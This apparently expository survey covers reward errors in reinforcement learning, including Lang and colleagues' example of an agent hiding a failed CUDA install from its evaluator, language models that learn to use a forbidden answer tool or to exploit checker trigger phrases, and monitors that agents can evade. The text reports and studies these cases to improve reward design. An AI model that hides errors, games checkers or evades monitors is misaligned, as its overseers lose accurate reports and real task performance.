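A policy can meet the first definition without intent to deceive, because the definition refers only to errors and returns. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second definition with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

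They prove that when each state determines its observation, at least one of these failures occurs whenever training picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is. This is because J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻ for every policy. If the learned policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the optimal policy, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, so its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

### The hidden error message

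In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Installing only the drivers gives a return of 1, and installing both gives 11. A failed attempt at CUDA gives −4, or −5 if the agent hides the error message. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and nothing after that, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed attempt at CUDA.

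Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 0.5 probability of hiding a failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. The table compares this with a second case where CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time and the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is 0.9.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return, first case | Believed return, first case | True return, second case | Believed return, second case |
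|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the policy that hides errors. The evaluator overrates each hidden failure by 3, and half the attempts fail, so E⁺ is 1.5. This is deceptive inflation, with a regret of 0.5. The learner would show errors if the evaluator's suspicion were above 5/6, or about 83%.

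The second case shows why suspicion doesn't always help. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, because CUDA will probably fail. But the suspicious evaluator rates a silent log at −4.4, so a visible failure looks better than stopping. Training selects an attempt that usually fails, whose only advantage is that the log proves the agent hid nothing. This overjustification has a regret of 3.5, seven times as high as in the first case. In this task, if CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes the learner stop, because hiding errors always has a higher believed return than stopping.

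Lang and colleagues fitted a reward to the choices of a simulated evaluator and then computed the best policy for that reward. The policy switched between hiding and showing errors at the suspicion levels they had predicted. The experiment confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether real evaluators form beliefs this way.

### Recovering the true return

The learner in these examples treats the evaluator's choices as judgements of what really happened. It can do better if it knows the belief B. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices then determine the true return up to a constant and an extra term G′. Some assignment of rewards to states must produce G′, and G′ must average zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. The learner can recover the true return, up to the constant, exactly when zero is the only G′ that meets both conditions.

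The CUDA task fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the learner could add 100 to the return for a success with errors hidden, subtract 100 for a success with errors shown, and still match all of the evaluator's choices. It might therefore learn to value hiding errors highly, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

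In their other example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package whose successful installation leaves no message in the default log. Here the evaluator's choices do determine the true return. Lang and colleagues tried two settings of each task. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner that knew B found it in three of the four cases. That learner failed in the first CUDA case above, where it still hid errors, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second to luck.

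When no ambiguity remains, small mistakes in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. However, the learner still needs a nearly complete account of the evaluator's beliefs, with a probability for every possible run given every observation. Real evaluators don't think this way about complex tasks.

Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief by a short list of features, such as how firmly the evaluator believes the hand grasped the ball. They assume that the return is a weighted sum of these features, and that the evaluator applies the same weights to the features he or she believes are present. With the information that the evaluator saw a grasp where there was none, the learner can attribute the positive feedback to grasping rather than to holding the hand in front of the ball.

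A learner can recover the true return from an evaluator's feedback if the true features of every possible run are a linear combination of the features the evaluator infers from each observation. This condition fails if, for example, a robot sometimes damages its motor but nothing the evaluator sees ever suggests damage. The feedback then contains no information about how bad damage is.

The learner can use a richer list of features than the evaluator's, provided the richer list can express every return and all the feedback that the evaluator's list can, and meets the same condition for recovery. Lang and Forré suggest building such lists from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they present this as a preliminary proposal.

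*RLHS (2025)* addresses a different kind of error, in which evaluators mispredict the later consequences of an interaction. A person may see everything an AI system does and approve of its advice, but discover only after acting on the advice that it was harmful. Modelling what the evaluator failed to see wouldn't correct this, because the consequences come after the feedback.

### Showing the evaluator more

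Another approach extends what the reward channel covers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem of Lang and colleagues as an inequality. A worse policy can rank first only if the evaluation errors favour it over the best policy by at least as much as the true return it loses. To remove that advantage, a second language model, the monitor, reads the full record of a run and reports any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each report, and the program turns confirmed reports into penalties.

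One experiment used three small language models that answer questions by searching for information. The models also had access to a tool that revealed the correct answers, but they were forbidden to use it. The ordinary reward depended on the final answer, not on how the model found it. The models used the forbidden tool on less than 1% of questions before reinforcement learning and on more than 99% afterwards. The share of their answers that were correct without the tool fell from 16–33% to zero. When the monitor was included in training, use of the tool fell to 0.0% for all three models, and 38–47% of their answers were correct without it.

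The guarantee holds even with an imperfect verifier, provided its errors never rank a false report above a correct one and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. In one test, a verifier that rejected 24% of valid reports and accepted 7% of invalid ones kept use of the tool below 1%. With another that rejected only 2% of valid reports but accepted 51% of invalid ones, use of the tool stayed at almost 100%. The monitor also has to keep learning, since agents can learn to evade a fixed one.

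### How often real errors have this form

A defender of noisy rewards can reply that worst-case theorems don't establish how often such errors occur. Everitt and colleagues themselves call their no-free-lunch theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. In practice, people who install a camera don't expect its readings to be the reverse of the truth. The theorem of Lang and colleagues describes what must happen if training picks the wrong policy, but doesn't establish how often training does so.

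This reply has some merit, but rare errors can still do harm. An error that underrates a state changes the best policy only if that policy uses the state, whereas an error that overrates a state can draw the learner there from anywhere, as long as the learner can reach it and the observed reward is high enough. A reward channel can therefore be accurate for nearly every state and still train the wrong behaviour. One overrated tile in 25 was enough to draw Q-learning to it completely.

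The experiments can't show how common such errors are, because the experimenters built the errors in. Everitt and colleagues placed the corrupt tile, Lang and colleagues decided what to leave out of the log, and Li, Liu and colleagues supplied the forbidden tool. The robot hand is better evidence that these errors arise without anyone planning them, but one case can't show how common they are.

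## Whether the policy can influence the error

The two views rest on different assumptions about what a checker's mistakes depend on. If the mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, the policy can't change the error rates, and as long as J is positive, the errors just rescale the reward. If the mistakes depend on some other feature of the answer, the policy can get more reward by producing that feature, and the errors can change how policies rank.

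Suppose two checkers accept every right answer and also 10% of the wrong answers that a model writes before training. The first checker picks those 10% at random. The second accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 10% of the model's wrong answers. An audit before training would give both checkers a J of 0.9. But a policy that is always wrong and always writes the phrase earns an average of 0.10 from the first checker and 1.00 from the second. A policy that is right 90% of the time and never writes the phrase earns 0.91 from the first and 0.90 from the second, so the second checker ranks it below the policy that is always wrong.

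### Triggers in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by adding errors to a perfect checker. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. Their language models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can check such sums exactly, so the experimenters knew each model's true accuracy as well as its reward.

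They chose sums on which the models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. They trained the models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each of 64 new questions per step. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on 500 further questions.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
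| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word from programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors reduced Qwen's performance by at most 3.4 points and OLMo's by up to 13.5 points within the 500 steps. The systematic false positives did far more damage to both models.

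The two trigger words had different effects because the programming word taught the models to write something that looked like a program and invent its output, while with the polite word they put the word at the start and went on reasoning mostly correctly. Accuracy with the polite word then stalled because every answer containing it already earned the full reward. Part of Qwen's rise to 64.3% may not reflect better arithmetic, because the untrained model scored 20.6% at the sampling setting used in training but 53.3% with less random sampling.

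The initial error rate didn't predict how much the checker's errors hurt training. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on both sides of the right number, accuracy stalled. They then had it accept near misses on only one side. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the models did worse, probably because the reward now favored overshooting or undershooting.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Almost all right answers received no reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo found a way to make the language detector misclassify its English. This error reorders policies, since it puts a good English-speaking policy below a mediocre Chinese-speaking one, but a policy that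 is always right in Chinese still ranks first. If a checker instead rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can't avoid those questions, so it gets no useful signal from them.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

In another test, a wrong answer with the trigger words earned a reward only with probability p. A short calculation that is not in the paper explains most of the result.

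Let s be the share of ordinary answers that are right. Adding the polite word barely changes this share, so answers with the word earn p + (1 − p)s on average. This is more than s whenever p is above zero and s is below 1, so the model gains reward by using the word. Once it uses the word in every answer, the checker behaves like one with random false positives at rate p, and J is 1 − p. At p = 1, all answers earn the same reward and learning stops, which is the plateau. At lower values of p, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, so learning continues, but more slowly. Egashira and colleagues found that training improved as p fell.

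The answers with the programming word were almost never right, so they earn about p. They beat ordinary answers only while p is greater than s.

| Chance that the programming word earns a reward | Best policy if ordinary answers can reach 86% accuracy | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Write the word | Collapse |
| 80% | Answer normally | Long delay, without full collapse |
| 50% | Answer normally | Slight delay, and the model didn't exploit the word |

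At 80%, Qwen's accuracy first fell as if it would collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. That fits a trigger that earns more reward than ordinary answers early in training but less than a well-trained model can earn. The calculation doesn't explain why the models didn't learn to use the trigger at 50%, since only about 20% of their ordinary answers were right at the start. Their arithmetic accuracy may have passed 50% before answers with the trigger word became common.

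### Predicting which triggers do harm

Egashira and colleagues propose two quantities for predicting the effect of a trigger. One is its initial frequency, the share of the untrained model's answers that contain it. The other is its conditional advantage,

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger t,

where A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have under a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions, and negative if they are right less often.

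To test this, they collected 10,240 answers from untrained OLMo and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 of these phrases, using a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Less common phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the right answers and also led to a plateau. Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared, because the models learned to answer correctly without them.

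Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a single predictor, the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues don't report this product, but it is easy to compute for the four phrases where they give both numbers.

| Type of phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a later step of the sum | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
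| Introduces the first step | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| Announces a check of the result | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Accuracy doesn't consistently rise or fall with the product. The product is more informative if its sign is read as predicting a plateau or a collapse, and its size as predicting the strength of the effect. The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the model exploited only the one that was twice as common, and it collapsed into repeating the prompt instead of answering. Four examples chosen as illustrations can't establish the rule, and a phrase that appears in 5% of answers is not very rare.

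Gupta and Joshi also say that the models ignored the programming word at 50% because its conditional advantage, C(t), was too low. If the term has its original meaning, that can't be the reason, because C(t) depends on the true reward and doesn't change with how often the trigger works. The word's advantage under the faulty checker fell instead.

A developer can calculate C(t) only for a known trigger and with a trustworthy checker, so the predictor helps least with weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Its value also depends on the model as well as the checker. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote the programming word during training, so the error that ruined the other models had no effect on it. Similarly, when the checker accepted any answer of a certain length, most models had trouble hitting that length, so the error only delayed them.

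Chance can decide whether a model finds a weakness in the judge that scores it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged the answers and nobody added errors on purpose. Five of ten otherwise identical training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Occasional use of a perfect checker can help. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step in the plateau cases, training was slower but no longer plateaued. The models kept the trigger, so the faulty checker accepted every answer and gave them no useful signal, while the perfect checker still rewarded right answers. In the collapse case, the faulty checker rewarded behaviour that ruined the answers, and the perfect checker prevented the collapse only when used on every second step.

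### Leaky unit tests

Systematic false positives don't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write Python programs for 250 tasks from MBPP, a public collection of programming problems. One group of models was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task. The other was rewarded for passing a different set of about 105 tests per task. The original tests are leaky, meaning that some wrong programs pass them, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the analysis in advance so that the results couldn't influence it.

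After 400 steps with five random seeds, the leaky tests had raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the models trained on leaky tests had a pass rate on the stricter tests only 0.20 points lower than that of the other models. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest negligible difference.

The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. It then stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third, and it didn't grow when training was extended to twice the length. This part of the analysis was mostly exploratory. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives in the first family and confirmed that about 48% were wrong programs, while the rest included artefacts of the tests. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs.

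This fits the account based on triggers, because the policy can't learn anything general from a leaky test. The programming word in the arithmetic task earned a reward on every question, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next one. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually fails those for another. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different. To exploit the tests, the model would have to learn a separate mistake for each task, and replacing a right program with a wrong one that also passes would not increase its reward.

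Zhang could also predict where the false positives would occur. Before training, he had the model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that the tests later rewarded. The policy doesn't choose its tasks, so it can't shift toward tasks where false positives are common.

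Errors that vary by task can still reorder policies. Suppose half of the tasks have perfect tests, and the other half have tests that accept every right program and 70% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.3. Policy A solves 90% of the well-tested tasks and 50% of the poorly tested ones, while policy B solves 60% and 90%. B solves more tasks overall (75% against 70%), but A earns a higher average reward (0.875 against 0.785) because the error gives the poorly tested tasks too little weight. A policy that solves everything would still rank first, so the damage is more limited than with the programming word.

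Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about larger models or longer training. A more capable model might find something that many test suites have in common.

### False positives in vision-language rewards

Robotics researchers often lack a program that can check success, so some use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to judge whether an agent followed an instruction. The model converts the video of the agent's behaviour and the instruction into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. The reward is their cosine similarity,

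E(τ) · E(l) / (‖E(τ)‖ ‖E(l)‖),

where E(τ) is the embedding of the behaviour and E(l) that of the instruction. It is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu et al., 2024) describes two ways this measure produces false positives. Similarly worded instructions can have similar embeddings even if they require different outcomes, such as taking a red pill or a blue one. The measure is also insensitive to missing or reordered steps, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high reward for only picking up the tool. When Huang and colleagues reversed videos, negated instructions or cut off half of a task, the similarity stayed high, even though they had trained the models on such mismatched examples.

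They then trained agents on these rewards in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to collect a key and leave the room, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a navigation task, an agent without the vision-language reward scored 24.9, while agents with two versions of it scored 12.4 and 19.4. In Crafter, a survival game, the scores were 16.8 without it and 9.4 and 10.8 with it. About 98% of the rewards that these models gave on Crafter test recordings were correct, so accuracy on recordings was a poor predictor of their effect on a learner. The errors don't fully explain the Crafter result, though, because the fixed list of instructions also held the agent back. For example, it had no instruction for what to do when zombies attacked.

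A second experiment removed such complications by replacing the vision-language model with simulated reward models that read the player's position directly from the game. The agents had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. All agents in the table received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The learning score measures how quickly their total reward rose during training.

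| Reward added to the exploration bonus | Learning score | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exact reward for each instruction, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Reward for each instruction, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Adding a reward with false positives was worse than adding none, but the agents in the first row still had their exploration bonus. The result therefore doesn't show that a faulty reward is worse than no guidance at all. Without the bonus or any other added reward, agents never reached the exit, while the exact reward alone was enough for all of them to reach it.

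In the last row, an agent that completes every instruction still earns the maximum total reward, so the error did not create a false best policy. Huang and colleagues note that training should in theory eventually produce such an agent. In practice, the agents kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, which was to walk to the door, without first getting the key that opens it. The error raised the rank of a bad policy that was easy to find, and the agents rarely moved from it to a better one.

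Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They also compared the two directly, but the amounts of error weren't equivalent, because the false-negative version removed rewards from a percentage of the target states, while the false-positive version added small rewards to the same percentage of the whole map.

Their remedy reduces what a policy can gain from a false positive. The program gives a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and lowers that reward if the model has recently reported success on that instruction very often. This raised one agent's Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5. In Crafter, it lowered the same agent's score from 9.4 to 8.0, because survival depends on repeating actions such as drinking, and the program treated the repetition as a sign of error.

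### Fresh noise and a fixed bump

A reward can contain fresh random noise, or a fixed bump that adds reward in the same place every time. The effects of the two are easy to calculate for the kind of policy that Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, use to control simulated robots. Their algorithm aims for a policy that chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

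exp(α · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return after that action and α controls how strongly the policy prefers high estimates.

In an invented example, action A has a true value of 1.0 and action B a value of 0.8. With α = 10, the policy should choose A about 7.4 times as often as B. If each observation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single observation is nearly useless for telling the two apart. After 100 observations of each action, the error in each average has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the policy is usually close to the correct policy.

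A fixed error that adds 0.5 to the reward for B gives that action an apparent value of 1.3, however many observations the learner collects. The policy then chooses B about 20 times as often as A. An error of 0.1 would leave A ahead, because a fixed error changes which action ranks highest only if it exceeds the true gap between the actions.

### Measuring errors on the policy's own behaviour

To find out whether a particular system's error rates change as the policy learns, a developer can sample the policy's behaviour at several points in training and have people or a more reliable checker judge it again. The first samples have to come early. In the arithmetic task, the checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

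A rising false-positive rate doesn't always mean that the policy is exploiting the checker. Suppose a policy gives 50 wrong answers out of 100, and the checker accepts 5 of them, a rate of 10%. After training, the policy gives 20 wrong answers, including the same 5, so the rate is now 25% although the number of false positives hasn't changed. The developer should also track false positives as a share of all answers. If that share grows, and especially if the new false positives have a feature in common, the policy has probably found a trigger.

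Error rates measured on a fixed set of answers can quickly go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They suspect that audits before training understate how many exploitable false positives a policy will find, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of a robot arm, gives an idea of how much the policy's own behaviour can matter. The study used a world model, a neural network that predicts a video of what the robot's actions will cause, and compared its predictions with 50 real clips of the robot handling objects, 30 successes and 20 failures. After training on expert demonstrations for these tasks, the world model predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. After further training on the policy's own attempts,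 it did so in only 1, while its correct predictions of success fell from 28 to 26. J rose from 0.38 to 0.82.

These errors in the predicted videos can affect the reward in the same way as errors in a reward checker, because a separate reward model judges the videos and the policy trains on those it accepts. Guo and colleagues updated the world model with new attempts in both rounds of training. They fine-tuned the reward model only in the first round, so its error rates on the second round's behaviour would need a new measurement.

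## The view that a reward should be judged by how it ranks behaviour

Error rates measure how often a reward channel is wrong, but an ideal learner responds only to how the reward ranks its policies. Some researchers therefore instead measure how well that ranking agrees with the correct one. This approach also suits the people who know a task best, such as a driving instructor who may be unable to write a formula for good driving but can easily tell which of two drives was better.

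### What each correlation ignores

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the true and observed values follow a rising straight line. Multiplying either by a positive constant, or adding a constant, doesn't change it, but bending the line lowers it. Spearman's rho replaces each value with its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau compares the items two at a time:

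τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

If neither score has ties and the two scores put a share p of the pairs in the same order, tau is 2p − 1. Rho and tau depend only on order, so changing the gaps between items' scores affects neither as long as the order stays the same.

The walker's three policies (long stride, shuffle and stumble) had true returns of 10, 8 and 3. Channel A halved these returns, and channel B ranked the shuffle first. The table adds a channel C, which greatly exaggerates the best policy's return but keeps the three policies in the same order.

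| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed returns | 5, 4, 1.5 | 5, 7, 1.5 | 100, 5, 4 |
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Pearson's correlation is higher for B than for C, although a learner would adopt the shuffle under B and the long stride under C. The rank correlations are the better guide for choosing among these three policies.

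Curvature can still change how policies rank. Suppose a fourth policy flips a coin at the start of each run and then either strides or stumbles. Its true return is 6.5, below the shuffle's 8, but channel C gives it 52 and the shuffle 5. The rank correlations didn't show this reordering because the sample contained no policy that randomized this way.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built a measure for designers who have no true reward to compare with. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of gambles over trajectories. A program then works out which member of each pair has the higher expected return under a proposed reward and discount factor. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

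σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X₀ the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person. This is tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

For example, suppose that of 10 pairs, 7 agree, 2 disagree and 1 is tied only under the reward. Tau-b is (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9), or 0.53. Leaving out the tied pair would give 5/9, or 0.56, and counting it in full would give 5/10, or 0.50. Tau-b is the geometric mean of these two values.

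Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a car. Driving safely returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and crashing returns −50. A reckless policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The reward orders five of the six pairs of options as people do and reverses one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

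Without the gamble, the reward would rank every pair as the person does, and the coefficient would be 1. The reward puts the outcomes in the right order but penalizes the crash too little. Staying parked would rank above the reckless policy only if a crash returned less than −90.

Some changes to the reward that preserve the ranking of policies also leave the coefficient unchanged. For runs that never end, Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or adds a constant to it. Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave it unchanged only if both members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. If one trajectory starts where the potential is 5 and the other where it is 0, the first loses 5 relative to the second, which can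 reverse a close comparison. Clips cut from different parts of a run often have different distributions of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The agent has to avoid hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick the reward function that fitted it. They chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings.

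The ranking in this study came from the task's own performance score, used in place of an expert. The result therefore shows that people can use a coefficient computed from a correct ranking, but not how well the method works with rankings from people who make mistakes.

### Training a reward to agree with people

In a sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave designers a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by judging pairs of landings. Agents trained with the finished rewards landed on the target 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% otherwise.

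The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people. The mean and standard error for the group of five are both 0.20, which is possible only if one designer's agents nearly always succeeded and the other four's nearly always failed. If one more designer in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been considerably smaller.

Even with the coefficient, designers adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also trained rewards automatically. The coefficient itself is a poor training objective, because a small change in the weights usually reverses no pair and so gives no direction of improvement. Their smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

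y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if the second, and G₁ and G₂ are their returns. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper, until the formula simply counts agreements and disagreements.

In that limit, Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels don't change which reward scores best, provided that each pair's label is more likely to be right than wrong and that some available reward fits all the correct labels. The argument resembles the one about faulty checkers. If a pair gets the wrong label with probability η, its average contribution is multiplied by 1 − 2η, which is Youden's J for a checker whose error rates both equal η. The proof doesn't cover a person who misjudges one sort of behaviour most of the time.

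They compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy, the standard objective for learning rewards from preferences, on four tasks.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on target | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

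Of the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy, only the one in lap time is statistically significant. In Gran Turismo, a racing simulator, the only reward weight being trained was the one on progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, while cross-entropy left it at 0.5. Some preferences contradicted the rest, and cross-entropy gives the worst contradictions a large influence, so they cancelled out much of the useful signal. Soft-TAC nearly ignores them because its tanh function is almost flat for large contradictions. The low returns on Reacher and Hopper show that a reward trained to match human preferences can still be a poor substitute for the task's own reward.

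### How many comparisons the coefficient needs

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient to avoid compute-intensive training runs. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the program trained agents on only the five with the highest coefficients. A vision-language model then chose the better driver in each pair of agents, and these choices were used as preferences in later rounds. The model's choices matched those of human experts on 74% of comparisons, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%).

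Ma and colleagues pooled 400 of these preferences to test whether a reward with a higher coefficient trained the preferred agent. The coefficient predicted the preferred agent clearly better than guessing only when they computed it from about 100 preferences or more. Each of their runs collected 10 preferences per round and at most 40 in total, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little. The test may overstate the coefficient's accuracy, because the preferences used to compute it were also among those used to test it.

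A rough calculation makes the result plausible. With n independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error of the coefficient is 2√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share of agreement. For p = 0.7, this is 0.29 with 10 comparisons, 0.14 with 40 and 0.09 with 100. Two rewards that agree with the judge on 70% and 60% of pairs have coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2, a difference that is easy to miss with only 40 comparisons.

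In the grid world, by contrast, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. Twelve ranked trajectories already give 66 pairs, and a small grid allows far fewer behaviours than a racing simulator.

Ma and colleagues also replaced each clip's return with its average reward per step, because their clips varied in length. As a result, the coefficient does not change when a constant is added to the reward at every step. That is reasonable for a long race, but in a task that can end early, the coefficient would not reflect an added constant that favours longer runs.

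### Distances between rewards

If the true reward is known, a designer can compare the two reward functions directly, without sampling any behaviour. The difficulty is that two rewards can look very different and still rank all policies alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a distance called STARC, which removes the harmless differences before it compares anything:

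1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and successor-state redistribution, and take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide that reward by the square root of its sum of squares, which removes the scale. (If it is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.)
3. Take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

The distance runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way for the given dynamics and discount factor. A reward and its negative are at distance 1, unless the reward rates all policies equally.

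Suppose the walker picks one of its three gaits at every step and nothing else changes, so there is only one state. Potential shaping can then only add the same constant to every gait's reward, and the version with the smallest sum of squares is the one whose rewards average zero. In this case, the STARC distance is √((1 − r)/2), where r is Pearson's correlation between the two rewards across the gaits.

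If the true rewards for the gaits are 10, 8 and 3 per step and the two channels report the figures given earlier, channel B is at distance 0.32 and channel C at 0.37. Channel C is further away because it misranks many policies that mix gaits. Yet a learner that found the best policy would lose no reward under C and would adopt the wrong gait under B. A distance of zero guarantees that the best policy stays best, but the size of a positive distance doesn't show whether the best policy has changed.

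EPIC, an earlier distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, is also unaffected by potential shaping. Muslimani and colleagues object that such distances need a true reward, which designers rarely have. A reward that designers trust may be a poor substitute for the true one. In the Gran Turismo experiments, Ma and colleagues measured how closely each generated reward correlated with the expert-designed reward of GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. The closeness of the match had almost no relation to how well the resulting agent placed in races (a correlation of −0.18, where a lower place is better). Several agents trained on generated rewards beat GT Sophy.

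### Ranking the frames of a video

Robot reward models are neural networks that take images from a robot's cameras and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and output a score for how well the task is going. Real videos come without a true reward, so developers often compare the model's scores with the order of the frames, because later frames in a successful demonstration are usually closer to the goal. One such test, value-order correlation, is Spearman's rho between the model's predicted progress and the frame order, averaged over successful videos.

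A model can get a perfect value-order correlation of 1 without using any information about the task. If it outputs only the share of the video that has elapsed, its predictions rise at every frame. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, makes the same objection. Value-order correlation also compares only moments within one video, so a model could have a correlation of 1 on every successful video and still give failed attempts higher scores than successful ones.

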